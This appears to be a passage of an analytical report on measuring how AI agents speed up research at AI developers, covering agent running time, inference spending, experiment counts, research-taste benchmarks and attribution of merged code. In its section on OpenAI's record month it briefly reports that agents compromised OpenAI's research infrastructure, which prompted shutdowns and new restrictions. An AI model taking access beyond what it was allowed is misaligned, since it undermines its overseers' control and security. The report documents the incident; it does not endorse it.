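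### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on September 6, 2026, reported that until June, agents in the research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or 24.8 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. The median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, the public prices for software that calls OpenAI's models directly, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000.

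OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on November 18. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the report's usage figures for October, which were an average of 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher and a median of $2,400 a day. The July median in the table below comes from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026).

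| Period in 2026 | Agent running time | Median usage per day, at public prices |
|---|---|---|
| July | – | $162 |
| Mid-August | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | More than $600 |
| October | 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day | $2,400 |

The dollar series fits the trend that Emberson found for Epoch AI in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. From August to October the median dollar value roughly quadrupled, while mean running time nearly doubled. The first figure is a median and the second a mean, so they are not quite comparable. If the gap is real, an hour of agent time came to cost about twice as much, perhaps because researchers moved to a more expensive model or because agents spent less of each hour waiting.

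The running-time figures may also have different denominators. The August figure is per day of human labour, and the October figure is a daily average per researcher. If that average covers all seven days of the week and researchers work five, 5.7 is equivalent to 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday, and running time grew by about 160% in two months. If the average covers only working days, running time grew by 84%.

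In its notes on method, OpenAI defines "researcher" as any member of the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The metrics cover most but not all agent usage, because staff change tools quickly. The totals are therefore somewhat too low, but growth could look too high if coverage improved during the year. The number of agents a researcher runs at once is a daily peak that includes subagents. According to eWeek, the running time also includes subagents. The September notes give no rule for counting time that agents spend waiting.

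The peaks are much higher than the averages. By October, more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays is 45.6 hours, equivalent to 1.9 agents running around the clock or nearly six running only during an eight-hour day.

Usage is also very uneven. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next four tenths each used at least $600. The average was therefore at least $940 ($700 from the first group and $240 from the second), even if the other half of researchers used nothing. That is well above the median of $600. The median better describes an ordinary researcher's day, while the average reflects the organisation's total use.

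OpenAI also sorted its researchers' agent tokens by type of work, using Epoch AI's scheme for the stages of AI research. In January, most of the tokens went to code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the output tokens. Agents may have contributed more to planning than this fraction suggests, since a decision to abandon a project takes a few sentences, while the code for an experiment takes thousands of lines. Running time, on the other hand, can exaggerate the work involved in monitoring, because an agent that checks a training job every half hour through the night can add twelve hours to the total with only a couple of dozen requests.

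Post counts also suggest that agents are giving more technical help. Since January, daily posts in one of the main channels where OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for technical support have fallen by more than half, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Researchers could be asking less for some other reason, but a decline would be expected if agents were answering questions that people used to answer.

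### Anthropic's figures and the problem of idle agents

Anthropic's figures are of a different kind from OpenAI's. In the same post that described its compute allocation, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents working at once on one of its platforms. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the company's whole workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. In the research organisation alone, the ratio was nineteen to one, according to a Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

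The figure of 30,000 is a count at one moment, so it does not determine how much work the agents did. If 30,000 agents ran all day, they would add up to 90,000 agent-workdays. If the count reached 30,000 for only ten minutes, those ten minutes would add 625 agent-workdays.

Anthropic's six-to-one ratio and OpenAI's 3.1 both measure running time in August, but OpenAI's figure covers a research organisation, while Anthropic's covers everyone from engineers to lawyers. Anthropic's ratio also leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to a Chinese account, 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*. Including those agents, total agent time at Anthropic first exceeded human working time in March 2026. Comparing Anthropic's figure of nineteen with OpenAI's 3.1 would justify the conclusion that Anthropic's researchers used six times as many agents only if both companies treated waiting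 time in the same way.

Agents seem to spend much of their time waiting for people. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Even employees in non-technical roles would need half of their working week to read everything their agents write. According to the Korean summary, agents spend about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for a person, as Dominguez (2026) also reports in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reads the study as showing that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in the Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for people causes 80% of session *delays*. If delays took up half of a session, for example, agents would spend 40% of it waiting for people and 50% working.

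Most of these accounts support the first reading. That reading and the six-to-one ratio both concern interactive agents, but whether they can be combined depends on what the six hours include.

- If they are hours in which sessions were open, agents worked for only 20% of them, and the ratio of working time falls to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 agent hours per employee hour.
- If the company has already removed the waiting, the ratio of working time is 6, and sessions were open for 30 hours per employee hour. An employee who works eight hours a day would then have the equivalent of ten sessions open around the clock.

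The first case seems more likely. The second is hard to imagine for a company's average employee, though heavy users with dozens of forgotten sessions could pull up the average. But the published summary of the study describes the figure only as "hours", and the two cases differ fivefold. The 80% might also be an average across sessions, which counts a five-minute session as much as a ten-hour one and so can't simply be applied to total hours.

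Doing the same with the research organisation's ratio gives 19 × 0.2 = 3.8, which is close to OpenAI's 3.1. The agreement may be a coincidence. The 80% waiting share is for the whole company, and it could be higher or lower for researchers who run long experiments. OpenAI's figure could also include waiting time. Still, the calculation shows that a sixfold gap between two companies could come entirely from how they count idle time. The companies could resolve this by each publishing both session time and working time.

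### What makes usage rise and fall

Usage is an input to research, so it can rise when the work goes badly. An agent that tries the same failing fix thirty times uses more tokens, time and money than one that finds the right fix immediately. Better models can reduce usage, for example when an agent needs 40 steps instead of 100. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. If research tasks followed the same trend and a company gave its agents the same work every quarter, the dollar value of its usage would fall by nearly half each quarter.

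OpenAI's figure still rose steeply. Its researchers must have given agents more work or harder work, used them more wastefully, or chosen much more expensive models than the tasks needed. The usage record doesn't show which of these happened. The share of delegated tasks that agents complete is more informative, but someone has to judge what counts as success.

Each of the four figures also responds to changes that have nothing to do with research.

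| Change | Tokens | Value at public prices | Running time | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff leave idle sessions open overnight | Same | Same | Up, if open sessions count | Up, if open sessions count |
| The developer cuts its prices | Same | Down | Same | Same |
| Servers produce tokens twice as fast | Same | Same | Down | Usually down |
| Agents split tasks among subagents | Usually up | Usually up | Depends on the task | Up |

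On July 30, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80%, according to Woolf. This lowered the cost of the 100-step task from $1.69 to $0.34. A developer can keep price changes from affecting its cost figures by valuing every period's tokens at the prices of one fixed date. It still has to choose a price for models its staff use before release, since those have no public price.

Public prices also overstate what usage costs the developer. OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running models for paying customers, reached 70% in October 2025, according to *OpenAI Achieves 70% Compute Margin Breakthrough Amid Enterprise Expansion Drive* (2025), which cites The Information. At that margin, serving $2,400 of usage would cost OpenAI about $720. This estimate is rough because the margin is a year old and also reflects subscriptions and discounts. The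 $2,400 figure could still be appropriate if OpenAI is short of chips and could have sold the same capacity to customers, because its researchers' usage would then cost it those sales.

News coverage tends to lose these distinctions. Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar, in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, that OpenAI's top researchers run up $23,000 a day in "compute bills", but the figure is usage valued at list prices, and the researchers are not billed for it. Fortune (2026) presented the 3.1 agent-workdays as a detail of "how AI is already helping to accelerate OpenAI’s research process". OpenAI repeated the number in *The work now within reach*, an essay about its business, to illustrate how better models make more work worth doing. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, objected that the figure measures running time and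 does not support the conclusion that research at OpenAI goes three times faster.

### The capital share of research spending

One way to put agents and people on the same scale is to compare what a company spends on each. The capital share, which is one of Chan and colleagues' metrics, is

$$\text{capital share} = \frac{\text{compute spending}}{\text{compute spending} + \text{labour spending}}$$

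OpenAI's November report includes a narrower comparison, of agent usage with labour costs, which leaves out the compute for experiments and training.

Whether the capital share counts all research compute or only the compute used by agents matters because experiments and training cost so much. Suppose a developer spends $400 million a year on researchers and $1.6 billion on research compute, so its capital share is 80%. It then gives every researcher a set of agents, which together cost another $100 million a year to run. The capital share rises only to 81%, although the company has changed how everyone works. If the formula counts only the agents' compute, the share rises from zero to 20%. This narrow share is much more sensitive to agent use, but it also depends more on how the company prices the agents. For a researcher who costs $2,000 a day and uses $2,400 of inference at public prices,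 the narrow share is 55%, but it falls to 26% if the same inference is counted at an internal cost of $720.

An outsider can check the broad version more easily, by comparing it with payrolls and suppliers' invoices. The narrow version requires a gateway log that separates researchers' inference from everyone else's, and a price for the researchers' inference.

### When staff compete on usage

Staff have had reasons to inflate usage. Early in 2026 some companies encouraged employees to experiment with AI and ranked them on leaderboards by how much they used it, 凤凰网 reports. This led to "tokenmaxxing", using as much AI as possible with little regard for what it produces. By the summer the rising cost of the best models was worrying managers, and more companies found that the productivity gains might not justify the bills. Meta and Amazon were among those that pulled back.

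The episode is good evidence that people respond when an employer ranks them by usage, but it doesn't show how much of the usage was waste, or that researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic behaved the same way. An individual can inflate the count very easily, even without running pointless tasks, because the employer pays for the tokens. Suppose an employee has ten unrelated tasks of ten steps each. If each task gets a fresh session with the same 20,000 tokens of starting material, the model reads 2.9 million tokens in total. If the employee does all ten in one long session, the model rereads the earlier tasks at every step and reads 11.9 million tokens, about four times as many for the same work. The value of the tokens at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices rises less, from $4.66 to $8.43, because most of the extra reading comes from the cache. People who have never seen a leaderboard also put unrelated tasks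 in one long session out of habit.

Such behaviour distorts some statistics more than others. Suppose 100 researchers average 5.7 agent-workdays a day, and ten of them each start leaving twenty extra agents running day and night. Each of the ten adds 60 agent-workdays a day, which raises the group's average to 11.7. If those ten were already among the heaviest users, the median doesn't change. OpenAI's dollar figures include a median, but its running-time figures are a total and an average, so a few people with many idle agents could raise them substantially. Publishing the median running time as well would help show whether this had happened.

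## The number of experiments run

A count of experiments is a closer measure of research than a count of agent hours, because an idle agent adds hours without launching anything. But the job scheduler records jobs, so somebody has to decide which jobs make up an experiment.

### From jobs to experiments

Besides the scheduler, researchers use experiment trackers, which save the settings and scores of each run for comparison. The scheduler has a more complete list because every job on the cluster goes through it, but the tracker makes it easier to see which runs are related, since researchers can put them in a named group.

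In the earlier example, an agent tested the effect of more mathematics data with twelve runs and restarted two that crashed. Suppose it had also begun with three smoke tests, which are very short runs that check whether the code works, and then launched a separate job to test each of the twelve trained models.

| What counts as an experiment | Count |
|---|---|
| Every job in the scheduler's log | 29 |
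| Every training job, including smoke tests and crashes | 17 |
| Every full training run that finished | 12 |
| Every question that the runs were meant to answer | 1 |

Counts differ most for sweeps. A sweep runs every combination of several settings, so four learning rates, four batch sizes and four model sizes make 64 runs. If the aim is to find the best combination, the sweep is one experiment. But a researcher who tried 64 combinations one at a time, choosing each after seeing the last result, could fairly claim 64 experiments. The scheduler's log would show 64 jobs in both cases, unless a script ran the whole sweep inside a single job, in which case it would show one.

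Failed runs are also hard to count, because the scheduler may mark a job as failed whether or not the researcher learned anything from it. A crash caused by a full disk teaches the researcher nothing about the idea, but training that becomes unstable because the learning rate is too high may be a result worth recording.

A workable definition of an experiment is one question together with all the runs meant to answer it. It counts once, when it has produced a result that someone can compare with a baseline. The mathematics test and the 64-run sweep each count as one experiment under this definition, and restarts and smoke tests add nothing. Someone has to write the question down before the runs start, for example as the name of the tracker group. Counts may still differ between teams, because one may write a broad question where another would write five narrow ones.

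This makes counts from two companies hard to compare. A trend within one company is more reliable if its staff keep the same habits, but agents change those habits. Some of the programmers in METR's second trial said that when they had agents, they attempted different types of tasks that suited the AI.

### Dividing the count by something

A bigger company runs more experiments, so the raw count needs a denominator. The obvious choices are the number of researchers and the GPU-hours the experiments used. A third is the number of results that changed a decision, such as whether to use a new training method for the next model.

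Suppose the invented company has 40 researchers and runs 400 experiments a month on its 10,000 GPU-hours. A year later it runs 1,600 a month. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| | First month | A year later, if the company grew | A year later, if experiments shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 400 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Researchers | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| GPU-hours | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
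| Results that changed a decision | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| **Experiments per researcher** | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| **Experiments per 1,000 GPU-hours** | 40 | 32 | 160 |
| **Experiments per result that changed a decision** | 10 | 10 | 40 |

If the number of experiments rose fourfold because the company hired people and bought chips, then experiments per researcher, GPU-hours per experiment and experiments per changed decision all stayed the same. If it rose because the experiments shrank, each researcher runs four times as many, but the average experiment uses 6.25 GPU-hours instead of 25, and the company needs four times as many experiments to change one decision.

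More experiments per GPU-hour can be good or bad, because researchers can raise this ratio by learning to test ideas on a small model before a large one or by running trivial tests. More experiments per changed decision isn't always a loss, because an experiment that confirms the existing plan can be worth running. If a week-long training run had a 10% chance of failing, a small test that came out as expected was still useful.

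The decision ratio is also the only one of the three that needs information from outside the logs and staff lists, because it depends on what the team would have done without the result.

### OpenAI's record month

In its September 2026 post, OpenAI reported the number of experiments per "active experimenter" since January 2025. The number increased through 2026 and reached its highest level in August. The increase coincided with wider use of Codex. OpenAI also noted that its available compute had grown significantly since 2025, which would let people run more experiments even without agents.

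The two sentences that report the record don't define an experiment or an active experimenter. Presumably an active experimenter is someone who ran at least one experiment in the period. Fortune described the same record as experiments "per researcher", which is a different ratio because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher.

Suppose 400 of an organisation's 1,000 researchers run 8,000 experiments in a month, an average of 20 per active experimenter and 8 per researcher. Agents then make it easy for another 200 researchers, who had never run an experiment, to run five each. The total rises to 9,000 and the average per researcher rises to 9, but the average per active experimenter falls to 15. OpenAI's ratio could therefore understate the effect of agents if they drew in many occasional experimenters, or overstate it if occasional experimenters stopped and only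 the heavy users remained.

The caveat about compute could matter more. If experiments per person doubled while compute per person tripled, the company would be running a third fewer experiments per GPU-hour. It might be wasting compute, or its researchers might be testing ideas on larger models, where the results are more likely to hold for the models the company releases.

August was also unusual. After agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July, the company shut down part of its training system and restored it with new restrictions. From July 20 to August 6, most of the chips running reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models were used to test the safety and security changes. It is debatable whether such tests belong in a count of research experiments.

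Restricting the strongest model can raise a count of experiments. OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7. In the reinforcement learning jobs that OpenAI analysed, Astra-class work used 59.2% fewer chips the following week, and work on other models used 17.2% more, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the chips in those jobs. If a run on another model needed a quarter as many chips as an Astra run and took as long, the shift would have raised the number of runs by about 11% while the chips in use fell by about 2%. OpenAI hasn't attributed the August record to this shift, and the series had been rising all year.

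Agents may also help more runs finish. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments reported falling attendance in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. If agents now repair runs that people would have abandoned, the number of runs finished will rise faster than the number started.

OpenAI's November post lists research experiments under "Outputs", next to lines of code changed and a score of model capability. They would fit better under the post's separate heading for measures of research activity. A finished run is an output of the work of setting it up, but the company does research to learn what to do next, and many finished runs don't provide that knowledge.

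### More ideas, or cheaper tests

METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees during its 11-week assessment, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). One researcher gave a plausible explanation of why experiment counts might rise. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports the researcher as saying that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that AI had led people to try far more ideas. Another employee thought that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's speedup. Hiring raises the raw count of experiments but not necessarily the count per researcher.

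This is anecdotal evidence from one person, but it is somewhat better than an estimate like "I am three times faster" because it describes a change in what people do, and some of that change should appear in the telemetry. If the researcher is right, the time from first writing code for an idea to first running it should have shortened, and tracker groups should show more distinct questions as well as more runs per question.

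A rising count may mean that researchers now test good ideas that once went untested, or that they have lowered their standards, since a test that takes an hour to set up needs much less justification than one that takes two days. Both can be true, as a simple model shows. Suppose a team ranks its ideas, and testing the *k*-th best is worth 10/*k* days of a researcher's time. The team tests every idea that is worth at least the time it takes to implement.

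| Cost of implementing one idea | Ideas tested | Days spent | Total value, in days | Average value per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 | 10 | 22.8 | 4.6 |
| 2 hours (a quarter of a day) | 40 | 10 | 42.8 | 1.1 |

In the same ten days, the team tests eight times as many ideas, but the value of what it learns rises by only 88%. The added tests are worth having, though each is worth much less than one of the original five. The numbers depend on how quickly the ideas get worse. If the thirtieth idea were nearly as good as the first, value would rise almost as fast as the number of tests. The model also leaves out the compute each test uses and the time people need to read the results.

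Faster implementation may also change how people come up with ideas. In March, METR (2026) described a game that simulated work with far more capable agents. Agents in the game implemented ideas as soon as players had them, so players made a rough version within a couple of hours and revised it, rather than spending days developing the idea as they would have before. One idea could then appear in the log as six experiments, five of which replaced thinking that used to leave no record. That may be a better way to work, but the number of experiments would overstate the number of ideas. Brinsa makes the related point that ten quick experiments can still yield nothing worth keeping.

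### Measuring the choice of experiments

Telling the two readings apart requires measuring how well researchers choose their experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) is a benchmark of research taste, which Sherburn defines as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. It measures only the last two.

The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks that resemble research at leading AI developers. The model under test acts as the Researcher and decides what to try. A separate Coder agent implements each experiment and reports what happened. Every model works with the same Coder, which keeps a model from scoring well just because it writes better code. The Researcher continues until it has used 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours have passed. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as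 the baseline.

The score is a ratio of compute:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert used to reach a given score}}{\text{compute the model used to reach the same score}}$$

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3. A model with that multiplier would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took an expert all 40. Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the experts did on average. The 95% confidence interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the evidence favours the model, but its lead could be slight or very large. The baseline also depends on how many experts took part. There were three per task on average, so their best attempt is good, but a larger group would probably have produced a better one.

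How fast models have improved since December 2025 depends on the measure. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores show no such change, with a doubling time of 14.6 months. One possible reason is that scores flatten out as a task goes on. If doubling the compute adds only three points, a model with a final score of 63 has twice the multiplier of a predecessor that scored 60.

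A company's log contains very little of what TasteVal requires. The company usually gives each problem to only one team, so there is no second attempt to compare. Its problems rarely come with an agreed score. The same person or agent often chooses the experiment and writes the code, so the log can't separate good choices from good programming. METR (2026) found in July that even most benchmarks of AI research ability report no human baseline, or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours.

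Good taste can also lower the number of experiments. Suppose every experiment in a TasteVal task takes two hours of H100 time. The expert who uses all 40 hours runs 20 experiments, while the model that reaches the same score in 17 hours runs about nine. A manager who judged them by number of experiments would rate the expert higher.

Choosing the problem, which TasteVal leaves out, is even harder to score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge which of two AI safety research proposals is better. No experiment settles that, so Baig and colleagues used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. To get enough agreement, they had the researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and kept only strongly held judgements. That left 92 pairs, and even on those they estimate that a human researcher would agree with the benchmark 77%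 of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An organisation that wanted to weight its experiment count by the importance of each question would need judgements like these for every experiment.

### Inflating the count

The invented company can raise its count from 400 experiments to 1,600 without learning anything new. It can split each experiment into four by recording parts of a sweep separately, add 1,200 runs that each use a tenth of a GPU-hour, or set its software to repeat every experiment three more times.

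| Method | Added GPU-hours | Experiments per researcher | Per 1,000 GPU-hours | Per result that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Splitting | 0 | 40 | 160 | 40 |
| Tiny runs | 120 | 40 | 158 | 40 |
| Automatic repeats | 30,000 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Dividing the number of experiments by the number of researchers reveals none of these methods, and neither would dividing by active experimenters, as OpenAI does. Dividing by GPU-hours reveals splitting and tiny runs, because both raise the count while barely changing the compute used. The sizes of the runs then show which of the two happened. Splitting cuts the average experiment to a quarter of its old size, while adding tiny runs leaves the old experiments at full size, with three quarters of the count coming from runs that use almost no compute.

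The GPU-hour ratio doesn't reveal automatic repeats because each repeat uses as much compute as the original. They are also the only expensive method. At Epoch AI's range of chip prices, the repeats would cost between $45,000 and $90,000 a month, and the tiny runs between $180 and $360. A tracker can detect exact repeats by comparing settings, but some repeats are legitimate. Because training involves chance, researchers often run the same settings several times with different random starting points to see whether a difference is real. Counting by question avoids miscounting these repeats, since they all belong to one experiment.

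The decision ratio reveals all three methods unless the company also inflates the number of decisions. That would be easy if researchers could declare afterwards that a result had changed their minds. A company could make this harder by having researchers record, before each run, their current plan and what result would change it. A reviewer could then compare the plan with what the team did next. Researchers might still write down a plan they never meant to follow, so that almost any result would seem to have changed it.

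## Who wrote the merged code

Merged code is code that somebody decided to keep, whereas researchers may learn nothing from a finished run. The repository records exactly which lines were merged and when. Authorship is much less certain, because the company has to infer from several incomplete traces whether a person or an AI wrote the lines.

### How a line of code gets an author

Most software companies keep their code in git, a program that stores every saved version of a project. In the earlier example, an agent rewrote a data pipeline to test the effect of more mathematics data. If the researcher wants to keep the new pipeline, its lines reach the shared codebase in six steps.

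1. The agent writes the text with an editing tool. The coding program logs the session, the file and the text that the agent inserted.
2. The agent or the researcher saves the change as a commit. Git attaches two names with email addresses. The *author* field is for whoever wrote the change, and the *committer* field is for whoever saved it in its present form. They differ when, for example, a colleague applies someone else's change to a newer version of the code.
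3. The commit message can end with a *trailer*, a line in a fixed format. A trailer that begins "Co-authored-by" credits another author. Some coding agents add one for themselves by default.
4. The researcher opens a pull request. Reviewers comment, and the researcher or the agent makes more commits in response.
5. Someone merges the pull request. Many teams "squash" it at this point, replacing all its commits with a single one, which can drop some of the names.
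6. A separate program later assigns the merged lines to the AI or to people, using whichever of these traces the company has kept.

Git copies the author's name from the settings of the machine that makes the commit, so an agent working on the researcher's laptop will usually commit under the researcher's name. Git also accepts any name entered in the author and committer fields. A cryptographic signature can tie a commit to the holder of a key, but the holder may have signed code that an agent wrote.

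Trailers are more informative, but each one covers a whole commit. An agent that corrected one line of a 500-line change gets the same trailer as an agent that wrote all 500 lines.

To attribute individual lines, the company has to match the text in the coding tool's log against the merged code. The result depends on how close a match must be. Suppose the agent wrote a 40-line function and the researcher renamed a variable that appears in 12 of the lines. Exact matching attributes 28 lines to the agent, while matching that allows small edits attributes all 40. Allowing small edits also produces more false matches, since many short lines of code are the same whoever writes them.

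Three common situations cause trouble for every method.

| Method | A person edits the agent's text | A person pastes in text from a chatbot | A program generates the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author field | Credits whoever made the commit | Credits the person | Credits whoever made the commit |
| Co-author trailer | Credits both with the whole commit | Usually credits the person alone | Credits the agent too, if it made the commit |
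| Coding tool's log | Shows the text before the edits | Shows nothing | Shows the command at most |
| Matching log to merged lines | Depends on how close a match must be | Credits the person, unless the company also searches chat logs | Usually credits nobody |

Generated files matter because they can be very long. One command can produce thousands of lines that list the exact version of every library a project uses, and neither a person nor a model wrote those lines.

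*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses two of these traces from a software company. The company put a "created-by-ai" label on pull requests that it attributed to AI, but the researchers could not see how it decided. They used the logs of two coding tools to determine when each programmer started using AI, and used the label only to compare pull requests. They also removed automated accounts, which they identified by signs such as machine-generated branch names and repetitive text. Bots made about 38% of the entries in the review history. Many companies ran such bots long before they had agents, so counting every non-human account as AI would attribute years of routine updates to AI.

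Outsiders can see only the traces that AI leaves in public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) searched for these traces in the public repositories of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. The detection methods flagged nothing in the first quarter of 2024, which suggests that false alarms are rare. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests showed traceable AI use. This is a lower limit, because an agent that commits under a person's name without a trailer may leave no trace. Public repositories may also differ from the private ones where companies do most of their research. The result is therefore compatible with the much higher shares that companies report, but can't confirm them.

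### One set of lines, several shares

Once the company has attributed the lines, the calculation is simple:

$$\text{AI share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in L} a_i}{|L|}$$

Here *L* is the set of lines that the company counts, |*L*| is the number of lines in it, and $a_i$ is 1 if the attribution rule credits line *i* to the AI and 0 otherwise. The company chooses both the rule and the set.

Suppose a team merges 9,000 lines of code from agents and 1,000 from people. The agents' code includes 5,000 lines of tests, which check whether other code works. Within a month, the team deletes 2,000 of the agents' other lines.

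| Lines counted | Agents' lines | People's lines | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All merged lines | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |
| Lines that survive the month | 7,000 | 1,000 | 87.5% |
| Surviving lines other than tests | 2,000 | 1,000 | 67% |

Agents wrote nine lines for every line people wrote by the first count, but only two by the last. The last count isn't necessarily the correct one, because tests are useful, and agents may write tests that people would have skipped for lack of time. Deletions can also be planned, as when researchers write code for one experiment and remove it afterwards. But a reader who hears "90%" probably imagines the code that makes the product work, and the last count is closest to that.

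The attribution rule can change the AI's measured share of merged code as much as the choice of which lines to count. Suppose agents wrote 9,000 of 10,000 merged lines and people wrote the other 1,000. If 800 of the people's lines are in commits with an agent's trailer, a rule that credits whole commits to the AI puts its share at 98%. A rule that credits only lines exactly matching the agents' output puts it at 72% if people made small edits to 1,800 of the agents' lines.

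### The published figures

Anthropic has published the longest series of figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, and above 80% by May 2026. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, quote a newer Anthropic figure of more than 90% as of November. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's early 2026 figure for Google.

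| Date | Company | AI share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code |
| Early 2026 | Google | 50% | "New code" |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production and attributable to Claude |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | More than 90% | Code merged into the codebase |

Only the May figure is defined in much detail. In a footnote, Anthropic explains that its leaders' public estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production. It calls the 80% conservative because the attribution process has gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include automatically generated files.

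Those gaps make the trend harder to interpret. If Claude wrote a tenth of all merged lines but the process failed to attribute them to it, fixing the process would raise the measured share from 80% to 90% without any change in who writes the code. Claude may well have written more of the code in November than in May, but two lower limits measured six months apart don't show how much more.

Google's term "new code" is vaguer. It could mean lines merged, or the characters programmers accepted from an AI's suggestions as a share of all the characters they entered. The two measures would differ if programmers often accepted suggestions and then deleted them before merging.

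Some companies also report how much code they produce. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is for the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, puts output per engineer at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. The essay gives the old level as that of 2021 to 2025 in one place and that of 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024, so any baseline from 2021 to 2024 gives nearly the same ratio, but output began to climb in 2025.

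The figure's denominator also includes more people than the word "engineer" suggests. According to Kwa, the company's graph divides by the number of active contributors, meaning everyone who has authored code in the past twelve months. If salespeople start merging small changes with Claude's help, the total rises but the average per contributor may fall.

Readers can check Anthropic's share and volume figures against each other. If engineers merge eight times as much code as they did in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times as much code per engineer as their total in 2024. People probably don't type 60% more code than they did before they had agents, and one employee quoted in the essay had written none for about five months. The footnote gives a more likely explanation, that much of the remainder is generated files and Claude's unattributed work. The calculation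 is rough, because the true share was above 80% and the two figures may not cover the same repositories.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were contributing code faster. It warned that code is simple to count, but that it is unclear how closely such counts track progress in research. Its November report still included the number of lines of code changed, which measures activity in the codebase regardless of who wrote the lines. This number can also be larger than the number of lines added, because git's usual summary counts an edit to one line as one deletion and one addition.

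### The 90% claim of 2025

In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That October, he said this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When the interviewer asked whether the model now wrote 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it did on many teams, but not uniformly. News articles reported the first statement.

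Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined the claim the same month, using Amodei's statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but closer to 50% across the company. If those teams had produced a quarter of all merged lines, for example, AI's share on the other teams would have been about 37%.

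Redwood Research thought AI's share would be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count went beyond merged code to include all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once and thrown away. Suppose people and AI had each written 50,000 merged lines, and AI had written every throwaway script. The scripts would need to total 400,000 lines to bring AI's share to 90%, but only about 67,000 to bring it to 70%. Agents write short scripts constantly as they work, so either total is possible, but hardly any company would have a record of them all.

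Redwood Research also had to decide what counts as code. It left out code that models write as practice during reinforcement learning, and anything better described as synthetic training data. It included work that people would not otherwise have done, such as an extra web page for viewing results, provided it was the kind of thing employees sometimes do. If the practice code counted, the AI-written share at an AI developer would be close to 100%, because a model in training can write more code in a day than the staff write in a year.

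The 50% estimate is weak evidence because readers can't check the private conversations behind it. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish an official figure and explain how it measured the figure and what it included. The footnote in the 2026 essay partly meets this request.

Redwood Research's larger objection was that even if the 90% figure were true, it would be less impressive than it sounds. Redwood Research guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A reader might otherwise infer a tenfold increase from AI writing nine lines out of ten. Staff may also use AI wherever they can to learn how it works or to test their own company's product.

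A reader replied in the comments that engineers at good companies are responsible for the quality of the code they merge. The reader argued that the gain could be so small only if the quality of committed code had dropped a lot, and would have been surprised by a gain below fourfold.

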